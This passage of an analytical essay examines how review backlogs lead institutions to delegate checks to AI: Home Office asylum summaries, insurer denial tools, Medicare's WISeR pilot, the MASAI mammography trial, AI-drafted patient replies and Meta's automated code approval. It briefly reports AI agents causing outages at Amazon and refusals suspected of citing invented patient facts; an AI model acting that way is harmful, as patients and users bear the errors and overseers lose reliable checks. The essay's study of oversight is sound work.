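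Before caseworkers saw any summaries, technical specialists read them all and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore didn't test whether caseworkers would have caught the faulty ones. The 23-minute saving doesn't include the specialists' time. If they spent longer than that checking each summary, the pilot used more staff time than it saved.

Reviewers rechecked a sample of decisions and found a similar share acceptable with and without the tool. This is mildly encouraging, but the Home Office doesn't give the sample size, and the worst summaries had already been removed. The caseworkers it interviewed said the summaries hadn't influenced their decisions. That is weak evidence, because a caseworker who doesn't know that a summary left out a fact can't tell whether the omission affected the decision.

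Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tool, points out that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the faulty 9% were spread across nationalities, languages and simple or complex cases. If most came from long interviews through an interpreter, some groups would face an error rate much higher than 9%. Claimants are the people most likely to notice that the April visit is missing, but a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, says they don't see the summaries and, as far as its authors know, aren't told that the Home Office uses AI.

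The summary tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026. The next day, the minister Alex Norris answered an MP who had asked how the Home Office would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding and that staff regularly check the quality of decisions. He didn't mention specialists screening each summary, as they had in the pilot, and arrangements for continuing evaluation were still "being set out". By the earlier test for delegating too soon, the Home Office had a rough error rate for the summaries but hadn't shown that it could catch the errors in use.

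The duty to read everything limits how much time a summary can legitimately save. A summary can remind a caseworker of an interview from weeks ago, which is part of its purpose, but it can also save time because the caseworker skims the transcript. The pilot's figure of 23 minutes saved does not separate the two, and only the first saving would remain if everyone followed the rule.

### Did faster decisions move the queue to appeals?

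People who are refused asylum can usually appeal to an independent tribunal, where 90,341 cases were waiting in June 2026. When the US Board of Immigration Appeals sped up its decisions in 2002, much of its backlog moved to the federal courts, and something similar could happen here. The number of new appeals is:

new appeals = first decisions × share refused × share of refusals appealed

Suppose the Home Office makes 1,000 decisions a week, refuses half, and 80% of those refused appeal. The tribunal receives 400 appeals a week, and if it can finish exactly 400, its queue stays level. If AI helps caseworkers make 10% more decisions, the tribunal receives 440 appeals a week and its queue grows by about 2,080 a year, even if the decisions are as good as before.

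Summaries can't explain most of the present queue, though, because most of the growth came before the summary tool was in regular use. The queue rose from about 7,000 cases at the start of 2023 to about 42,000 at the end of 2024, by which time the Home Office had tried the tool on only a few hundred claims. When the queue stood at 90,341, the tool had been in regular use for about two months. The policy search tool may have contributed a little to the growth after 2024.

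In December 2022 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised to clear the older asylum claims within a year, and the Home Office hired caseworkers and replaced some interviews with questionnaires. In the Home Office's own checks, the share of sampled decisions that met its standards fell from 72% in 2022–23 to 52% in 2023–24. This decline happened without AI, and it matches what the toy model predicts when the value of a reviewer's minute rises. Faster decisions by people probably contributed to it, though new caseworkers' inexperience could also account for some of it.

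Refusals also became more common. The Home Office granted 67% of the claims it decided in 2023 and 47% in 2024, so the share refused rose from 33% to 53%. Under the formula, that increase alone means 60% more appeals from the same number of decisions. A law that took effect in June 2022 had set a stricter standard of proof for newer claims, and the mix of nationalities changed too. The tribunal didn't gain enough judges and hearing days to keep up.

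The tribunal's rulings offer a partial check on the first decisions. In 2024 its judges allowed nearly half of the asylum appeals they decided. Not all of the overturned refusals were mistakes when caseworkers made them, because claimants can bring new evidence and conditions in their countries can change. But the Home Office could compare appeal success rates for claims decided with and without an AI summary, if it records which claims had one. Because the tribunal is so far behind, the first useful results may take a year or more, and caseworkers will have used the tool on many more claims by then.

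## Health care and AI in insurance denials, screening scans and patient messages

A health insurer learns much less about its mistakes from appeals than the Home Office does, because so few patients file them. US insurers refused more than 49 million claims in 2021, and customers appealed only about 0.2% of those refusals, according to federal data reported by PBS. Insurers can therefore easily avoid measuring their errors. A breast-screening programme can measure its errors because it will often learn of a missed tumour within a year or two, when the woman goes to a doctor with a lump.

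### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, has used a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") for more than a decade. It checks claims against a fixed list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for each illness, and flags any that don't match. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Internal documents obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum indicate that Cigna's doctors signed these refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files. In two months of 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

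At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 70 doctors over the same two months.

The enormous volume of claims doesn't explain the refusals. Cigna had previously paid many of these claims without looking at them, because refusing one after a nurse and a doctor had reviewed it could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, expecting to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A proper review would probably have cost more than that, so the refusals would have saved money only if nobody read the files.

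The company could also have kept up with its claims by continuing to pay them, which takes no doctor's time either. In the toy model, a high value for a reviewer's minute can explain why a file goes unread, but not why the unread claim is refused, which profit explains better. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, told ProPublica that it had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars". He also said that it stops unneeded or harmful care and that everyone gains from lower costs. Some of the refusals were surely right, but a doctor can't tell which ones without opening the files.

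Cigna says it is "incorrect" that PxDx lets its doctors reject claims without examining them. It says the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody loses care because the reviews happen after treatment. The evidence against Cigna comes from company documents and former employees' accounts. The Hospitalist reports that two members have also sued in California, alleging that Cigna broke the state's rules on thorough and fair review.

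#### What a low appeal rate hides

Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. In a letter to the company, Congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited figures for prior authorisation, a different kind of decision in which an insurer must approve care in advance. About 80% of the refusals at issue there were reversed, according to ProPublica.

If both figures applied to PxDx, with 5% of patients appealing and 80% of those winning, appeals would have shown that 4% of all refusals were wrong. The true share could be anywhere from 4% to 99%, because nobody challenged the other 95% of refusals. It would be near 4% if people appeal only when they have a strong case. It could be much higher if people with strong cases pay instead, which is plausible when the bill is a few hundred dollars. Independent doctors could estimate the share to within about five percentage points by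 rechecking 400 randomly chosen refusals against the full files.

An internal appeal can also repeat the original mistake. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though only a test could have revealed one. An outside reviewer ruled in van Terheyden's favour seven months after the test.

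### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth uses it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that the US government funds mainly through fixed payments per member. The insurer therefore keeps more money when it covers fewer days in a nursing facility. In 2023 patients and families sued, alleging that the company used the tool in place of doctors' judgement to cut off coverage.

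Optum, the company's health services arm, denies this. It told Becker's that the tool helps staff inform families and caregivers about what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

Even so, employees may have had little freedom to depart from the tool's estimate. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to an average across many patients, staff had more freedom in each case but would have had to offset longer stays with shorter ones.

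No court has yet decided what role the nH Predict tool played, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves that question for later in the case. The surviving claims concern a promise in UnitedHealth's plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company behind the tool. Other policy changes may have contributed to the increase, and the finding doesn't show how many denials were wrong. The plaintiffs' widely quoted claim of a 90% error rate doesn't establish that number either, because it relies on how often appeals succeeded.

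There is little public evidence of a backlog. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of employees had taken part in decisions to end coverage, so people were still involved, though they could still have been overworked. The court ordered the company to hand over documents on projected savings, staff incentives and its internal AI board's oversight of the tool, which should make it much clearer whether profit was the motive.

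The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask that the case proceed as a class action, and a trial could start no earlier than about December 2027. The plaintiffs seek damages for overpaid premiums in their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). If they succeed, wrongful denials could cost the insurer more than the unpaid nursing bills.

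### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the US government's own insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled, had rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 it introduced the requirement in six states for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain. In this pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), private contractors use AI to help review the requests. According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, a licensed clinician must make the final decision on any refusal. That is a sensible precaution, though doctors also signed Cigna's refusals.

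The pilot was meant to cut waste and fraud. That concern had some basis, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes for wounds had risen by nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). There was no queue of requests for the AI to clear until the new requirement created one.

According to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, contractors began taking requests ten days before the first affected treatments to leave time for decisions. Contractors were supposed to answer within three days, but answers took 15 to 20 days at the University of Washington's hospitals, according to a report by Senator Cantwell's office. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS warned the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, about 459 cases still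 awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days.

#### Starting before the software was ready

CMS launched the pilot about six months after announcing it. A month before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, warned the agency that its software lacked some functions and that it hadn't fully tested the rest. Innovaccer planned to approve every request until the software was ready. These details come from records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS. Approving everything would have defeated the pilot's purpose but was safer for patients. However, Innovaccer's portal missed its extended opening date, and doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while waiting for answers.

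At least this part of WISeR was premature by the test for delegating too soon, because neither CMS nor Innovaccer could have known the error rate of unfinished software. CMS noticed the delays within weeks, demanded fixes and threatened to withhold payment, but wrong refusals are harder to detect than late letters. Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS questioned Virtix's pattern of denials, but a high refusal rate could mean careless review or many requests for unnecessary treatment.

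Some doctors suspect that the AI invents facts. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that a refusal cited a patient's numbness even though he had documented four times that the patient had none. Jeremy Friese, who runs Oklahoma's contractor, Humata Health, said he hadn't heard of any such errors and that 88% of requests get an "immediate yes" when the clinical data supports approval. That figure describes how quickly the system approves good requests and is little help in judging how often it wrongly leads to a refusal.

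#### Paying for refusals

CMS pays the contractors a share of the spending they avert. A contractor earns nothing from a refusal overturned on appeal, and a low quality score cuts its pay by 5 to 10%. In a made-up example, a contractor earns $100 per refusal and refuses 1,000 requests, 300 of them wrongly. If 5% of those 300 patients win on appeal and a low quality score cuts the contractor's pay by 10%, it earns $88,650. If it had approved the 300, it would have earned $70,000 with no penalty. In this example, wrong refusals would stop being profitable only if patients or their doctors won appeals against about three quarters of them.

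In practice they may overturn far more than 5%, because doctors can resubmit a refused request any number of times, which is easier than appealing. But each resubmission takes staff time that neither the contractor nor CMS pays for.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that back injections fell by 15% and other targeted services by about 20%. Use of services that Medicare had planned to include but left out did not decline, so the new requirement probably caused the drop. Injections were down 21% in the first quarter of 2026 and 9% in the second. Doctors may have learned what the reviewers wanted, or some patients may have received their injections late.

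The study couldn't show whether the patients who went without treatment had needed it. If most hadn't, WISeR may be doing what CMS intended despite its poor start. As with PxDx, auditing a sample of cases could settle this.

### Breast scans in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists usually read every screening mammogram. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to maintain this practice because they have too few experienced breast radiologists and too many scans. This shortage was a reason to try AI in mammogram screening.

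The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read scans that scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support. Its score alone determined whether a second radiologist read a scan, but a person still read every scan.

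Random assignment matters because radiologists who choose when to use AI might use it on the easier scans. MASAI assigned participants at random, so the two groups should have been alike in age, risk and everything else that affects how many cancers there are to find.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
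| Share of these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that false alarms did not rise significantly. The trial did not measure reading time, so the saving in working time could be somewhat different.

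Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Interval cancers, which appear between two screenings, help show whether the extra detections are useful. Radiologists missed some of these cancers on the earlier scan, while others grew afterwards. If AI had found only harmless tumours, or if single reading had missed dangerous ones, the interval cancer rate would have stayed the same or risen.

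The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could be due to chance, because the data were compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result showed that AI-supported reading was not unacceptably worse.

The improvement in sensitivity also calls for some caution. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers wouldn't have come to light before the next screening. The position paper argues that they were mostly small, invasive tumours that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. Longer follow-up would show whether finding them early reduces advanced cancers later.

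#### Why this delegation passed the test

The MASAI trial measured the AI method's error rate before anyone adopted it more widely, and the researchers planned a safety check partway through. The check covered the first 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The researchers had set the minimum acceptable rate in advance at 3 per 1,000. That threshold was lenient, since the standard method found many more, but comparison with the women screened without AI was a much stricter test. The researchers could have stopped using the AI without creating a backlog, because half of the women were still getting double reading.

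The trial does least well on the test when it comes to whether errors can be undone. If a doctor finds a missed tumour eighteen months later, the delay in treatment can't be reversed. But double reading also misses tumours, so the fair question was whether using AI would mean missing more of them, and the trial was large enough to give a reasonable answer.

A hospital where one radiologist already reads each scan can't halve its readings this way, because it has no second reading to cut. The software can also change after the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. An update may well be an improvement, but it changes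 which scans get a second reader, so a screening programme would need to check the new version on its own scans.

A programme could also use AI to add a check instead of removing one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This protects the radiologists' independent judgement but doesn't reduce the number of scans they have to read.

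Germany has used AI in its national breast screening programme, where radiologists read hundreds of mostly normal images a week. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that the programme is short of radiologists and that wider age limits are likely to add work. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the randomised MASAI trial remains the stronger evidence.

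### Chest X-rays and skin referrals

MASAI kept one radiologist on every scan. There is less evidence for letting AI clear patients with no specialist involved. A Danish study published in 2024 tested commercial software on chest X-rays from about 2,000 adults. The software could have cleared an estimated quarter to half of the normal X-rays without missing more critical findings than the radiologists' original reports had. But when the software did miss something, the consequences tended to be more serious than when the radiologists did. The study used finished cases, so it doesn't show how a hospital would fare if it relied on the software.

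In May 2025 England's health technology assessor, NICE, conditionally recommended software called DERM for people whose family doctors had referred them urgently for suspected skin cancer. DERM analyses a magnified photograph of the mole or lesion and can discharge low-risk patients without a dermatologist's review. There is a shortage of dermatologists, and NICE thought DERM might roughly halve the number of patients who need to see one. The recommendation lasts three years, during which hospitals have to collect more evidence. There was particularly little evidence on how well DERM works for people with black or brown skin.

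A temporary recommendation is a reasonable compromise when long waits are dangerous, but it works only if hospitals follow up the patients they discharge. Suppose 1,000 people are referred, 60 of them have cancer, and the software correctly flags 97% of the cancers and clears half of everyone else. The hospital would discharge about 470 people, roughly two of whom have cancer. If it rechecked 100 of them, the sample would have only about a one in three chance of including a missed cancer. Matching every discharged patient against later cancer records would be far more informative but would take longer.

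### Drafted replies to patients

When the pandemic began in 2020, the number of messages US doctors received from patients rose by more than half and stayed high. Most of these messages bring in no payment, and doctors often answer them in the evening. Volume therefore explains the use of AI-drafted replies much better than it explains the use of PxDx, though hospitals also have a financial interest in keeping doctors from quitting.

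In a simulation published in 2025 by researchers at MedStar Health, a hospital group in the Washington area, 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts. The researchers planted errors in four of the drafts. Depending on the error, 35 to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty draft unedited. On average they missed about two thirds of the errors, including some in drafts they had edited. Only one doctor dealt with all four.

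With 20 doctors, these percentages are rough, and a result of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 60%. The doctors also didn't know the patients, and a doctor who remembers someone's kidney disease may notice a bad suggestion that a stranger would miss. On the other hand, the doctors had no real messages piling up while they worked. Errors were also probably more common than in everyday use, which should have made them easier to catch if the research on rare targets applies to text.

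In clinics, doctors have used the AI drafts sparingly. In a five-week pilot at Stanford in 2023, clinicians used about 20% of them. They reported less exhaustion and a lighter mental load, but spent no less time on messages. At the University of California San Diego, doctors with access to drafts spent 22% longer reading messages and wrote replies that were 18% longer, and the time they took to reply didn't fall. The time saved on writing seems to have gone into checking the drafts. These were early systems, so newer ones may save more time.

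The share of replies that contain a missed error depends on how often doctors use the drafts:

share of replies with a missed error = share of drafts used × share of those with an error × share of errors missed

If doctors use 20% of AI drafts, 5% of those contain an error and doctors miss two thirds of the errors, about 7 replies in 1,000 go out with a mistake. If they used 80% of drafts, the number would rise to 27, even if the AI's error rate and the doctors' attention stayed the same. The real figure could be lower at 20% use, because doctors presumably pick the best drafts, but a doctor with 60 unanswered messages has a reason to be less selective.

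## Software teams with more code than people can review

Software teams produce most of the code they have to review, unlike doctors, who can't control how many patients write to them. AI lets a developer write far more code in a day, and that code still needs checking before it goes into use. Review has become the slow step at many companies, and some now let software approve changes that no person has read.

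A change to a program usually goes through five stages. A developer writes it on a separate copy of the code, saving progress in small bundles called commits, and then asks to add it to the main program by submitting a pull request. A colleague reviews the change and may ask for revisions. Once the colleague approves, the developer merges the change into the main program, and the team later releases a new version to users.

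Suppose a team can review 45 pull requests a week and submits 40. If AI helps it submit 44, the simple queueing model implies that the average time from submission to approval rises from one working day to a full working week. The team could avoid this by shifting developers' time from writing to reviewing, since the same people usually do both.

### How much of the extra code reaches users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured what happens to the extra code at each stage. They used data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where teams store and review code. Microsoft's internal records helped them identify when each developer first used an AI tool. They compared each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

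The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a task and work on it alone. The table shows the estimated output of developers who adopted all three.

| Stage | Output compared with using no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
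| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A seventeenfold increase in code led to only 30% more releases. Slow reviewers can't explain most of that gap, because the largest drop in growth, from 17.3-fold to 2.5-fold, comes before anyone reviews a pull request. AI may write longer code than a person would for the same job, and developers may throw much of it away. Review and release matter more in the drop from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold, but a release can contain more improvements than it used to, so counting releases may understate what users receive.

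Demirer and colleagues tracked new software in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. They found moderately more new apps but no increase in how much people used them in the three months after launch. The apps may be worse, or they may need longer to find an audience.

The study also estimates how easily AI output and human effort can replace each other, putting this "elasticity of substitution" at 0.25. At zero, neither could replace the other, just as a glasses maker short of lenses gains nothing from making more frames. At a very high value, they would be nearly interchangeable, like two brands of petrol. At 0.25, if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI output, a firm would raise its ratio of AI output to human effort by only about 2.5%.

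A simplified version of the model shows how restrictive that is. If code and review matter equally, then:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. One unit of code and one of review produce one unit of output. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited supply would add almost nothing more. Once code has grown tenfold, however, doubling review nearly doubles output. The equal weights are an assumption made for this example, but with any weights, a firm gains more from faster review as AI produces more code.

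### Slower reviews without more reported bugs

A firm can get through more reviews by spending more time on them or by checking less. The largest study of companies, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), suggests that most have so far spent more time. It uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams, to compare firms that had just adopted AI tools with firms that hadn't yet. The comparison is valid only if early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because much of the difference in timing comes from how long security and legal approval take.

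Their November 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. The software writer Chris Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises its results for firms that adopted coding agents:

| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Completed work items | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
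| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Review labour rose almost exactly as much as lines of code, so reviewers put in about the same effort per line as before. The longer approval times therefore probably come more from waiting and extra rounds of revision than from slower reading. In an August version of the paper, a larger share of changes needed revisions after firms adopted agents, which supports this explanation.

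This is an important counterexample to the idea that high volume leads reviewers to approve work without checking it. In the toy model, each minute of review holds up more work when the queue is longer, so reviewers check less. Software teams may differ because they have to fix most of their own mistakes, whereas a benefits agency can leave claimants to deal with much of the harm from its errors. A developer who skips a review to write more code also gains little, because the new code joins the same queue. The reviewers already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews, which should make errors easier to spot.

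Woodruff had argued two days earlier that most teams facing this much code end up approving it without properly reviewing it, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff still cautions that firms that pay to have their engineering measured are probably more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports doesn't show how many outages occurred. A security hole may also go unreported for years.

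The size of the gain in finished work is less certain than the delay. The August version, which used data to March 2026, found no significant increase in completed work items and ruled out a rise of more than 12%. The November estimate of 13.7% is just above that limit. Agents may have become more useful in the additional months, or the estimate may depend on which firms and dates it includes.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from another vendor of engineering data, Faros AI, that also show slower review. Across more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, spent 91% longer on review and had 9% more bugs. If the bug and merge counts cover the same work, these teams had 45% fewer bugs per merged pull request.

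### Evidence that people are checking less

In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 public code projects before and after AI agents began contributing. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more likely to end in approval. But the same thing happened among 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development. Developers in the projects with agents also wrote longer descriptions of their code changes and tested slightly more.

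Awan's comparison makes it unlikely that agents' pull requests alone caused the decline in review. AI may still have contributed, because developers in the comparison projects may have used it to write code under their own names or to help them review code. Public projects are also a poor guide to companies. Many public projects have only one or two volunteers, who may merge their own work because nobody else is there to review it.

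*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm that had set a public target of doubling its productivity. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and AI came to do more of the reviewing than people did. The share of changes that the firm merged held steady, as did the share that it later reverted, or undid. That is reassuring about the quality of each change, but if a firm reverts 2% of its changes and makes twice as many, it has twice as many faulty ones to find and remove.

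*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combines interviews with a survey of 2,590 people, about two thirds of whom use AI for at least half of their reviews. The interviews suggest that a growing number of pull requests pushes people to adopt AI review. But those who used it more didn't report less difficulty with the volume, perhaps partly because a person still has to deal with the AI's comments. One interviewee had agents collect the comments from many pull requests and rank them in a report, then went through them one by one.

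The clearest case of a backlog preceding delegation comes from Assembled, a smaller software company. *Code review bottlenecks*, by its technology chief, John Wang (2026), reports that the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after the company adopted coding agents. Engineers were writing much more code but merging only slightly more. Assembled then built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk pull requests. The company's earlier decision to use coding agents had created the backlog.

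Some firms have instead required more human review. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Amazon's retail business had a sharp rise in outages caused by its own AI agents, and that junior engineers there now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described a similar rule at another company, also introduced after outages. Such rules add work for senior engineers, whose time is scarcest, so sign-off could become a formality if the volume of changes keeps rising.

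The pressure to loosen review is likely to increase. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of software output up to 2031, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. Woodruff points out that a manager could shorten approval times through smaller changes and better tests, or by letting a model approve more changes, and that a chart of approval times would look the same either way.

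### How Meta merges code that nobody has read

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has published the most detailed account of automated approval at a large company. Over one year, the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% and the average length of a change merged by a person roughly doubled, so the amount of code per developer about tripled. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

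Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review); "diff" is the company's word for a pull request. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of checks, and a change that fails any of them goes to a human reviewer.

1. **Eligibility.** RADAR looks at who or what wrote the change and which code it touches. It excludes open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting rules. Meta also has an AI tool that makes routine edits from preset instructions. Each set of instructions needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts and few human rejections before its changes qualify. Daily limits stop any one set from flooding the system.
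2. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model ranks changes by how likely they are to cause an incident. Among automated changes, those from the most trusted instructions must fall in the safest 50%, and most others in the safest 20%. For changes that people wrote, the default is the safest 5%.
3. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and sorts each edit into safe types, such as deleting unused code, or risky ones, such as a possible security flaw. It can approve only if every edit is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
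4. **Automated tests.** The change has to pass fixed checks, which give the same answer every time and don't depend on a language model's judgement.
5. **Merging.** An approved automated change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it, and then joins the main program. For a change that a person wrote, the author may merge it at once and have a colleague review it later. If it passes stricter checks, it needs no human review at all.

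When a simple script makes the same edit in thousands of places, the edits skip the risk score and the AI review. Engineers approve the script once, and RADAR accepts its results.

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720, handling as many as 25,000 in a day. They say RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", which can't be literally true, since a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that changes with human review take more than four times as long. Time spent in review fell by 35%.

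#### Whether RADAR is safer than human review

Meta reverts the changes RADAR accepts at a third of the rate of other changes, and they cause production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. The comparison is unfair to human reviewers because RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe and leaves the rest to them.

Selection alone could produce much of the difference. In an example from Adams and colleagues, a risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would contain the remaining 40% of incident-causing ones, so their incident rate would be 44% of the average before anyone reviewed them. RADAR picks from a much safer group, then excludes any change the AI reviewer finds risky.

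Meta calculates RADAR's revert and incident rates from all the changes the system reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. If none of those were ever merged into the main program, they couldn't have caused an incident, and the rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high. RADAR's revert rate would still be roughly half that of human-reviewed changes, and its incident rate would be roughly one thirty-first of theirs.

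Meta's experts also examined the incidents by hand and judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This bears more directly on whether RADAR removed a useful check, but the number of incidents is probably small. If one in 1,000 ordinary changes caused an incident, RADAR's half a million would have caused about 11. It is also hard to judge in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed. Faults that take months to appear may be missing too, because at 25,000 changes a day, RADAR could have handled its entire total in about three weeks.

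Meta could settle much of this by also sending a random 1% of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers and recording what they find. Even at the peak of 25,000 changes a day, this would add at most 250 reviews a day. Over three months, it could yield thousands of comparisons, enough to estimate fairly precisely how often people object to a change that RADAR would have merged.

Meta has already loosened one threshold, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and RADAR now approves about 60% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that this didn't reduce safety. But they give one revert rate and one incident rate for all 535,290 changes, combining those from before and after the adjustment. If the newly admitted changes were twice as likely to fail, the combined rates might not show it.

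RADAR still does well on the test for delegating too early. Meta tracks how often the changes fail, releases new code to a few users first, and can usually restore the old version quickly if something breaks. It can also pause automation for any source of changes that causes an incident. The main exception is harm that a revert can't undo, such as a leak of users' private messages. RADAR is therefore a good example of a backlog leading to delegation when oversight was mostly ready, at least for the simple changes it started with.

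### Does anyone need to read every line?

When a script renames a function in 5,000 places, a reviewer would learn more by studying the script and testing it on a few difficult cases than by reading every edit. By the thousandth edit, the reviewer would probably have stopped paying attention, as users of coding agents do with permission prompts. Meta's practice of approving the script once is arguably stricter than line-by-line review, as well as faster.

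Spreading attention evenly is also wasteful when some changes are far riskier than others. Suppose a team has 3,000 minutes to review 1,000 changes, and reviewers catch errors at the rate in the toy model. If they spent three minutes on each change, they would catch 26% of the harmful ones. But suppose a risk score puts 60% of the harmful changes in the riskiest tenth, as in the example from Meta. If reviewers spent 30 minutes on each of those 100 changes and skipped the rest, they would catch 95% of the harmful changes in that tenth. That is 57% of all the harmful changes, more than twice as many as before in the same amount of time. The Swedish breast-screening trial concentrated radiologists' time in a similar way, although a person still read every scan.

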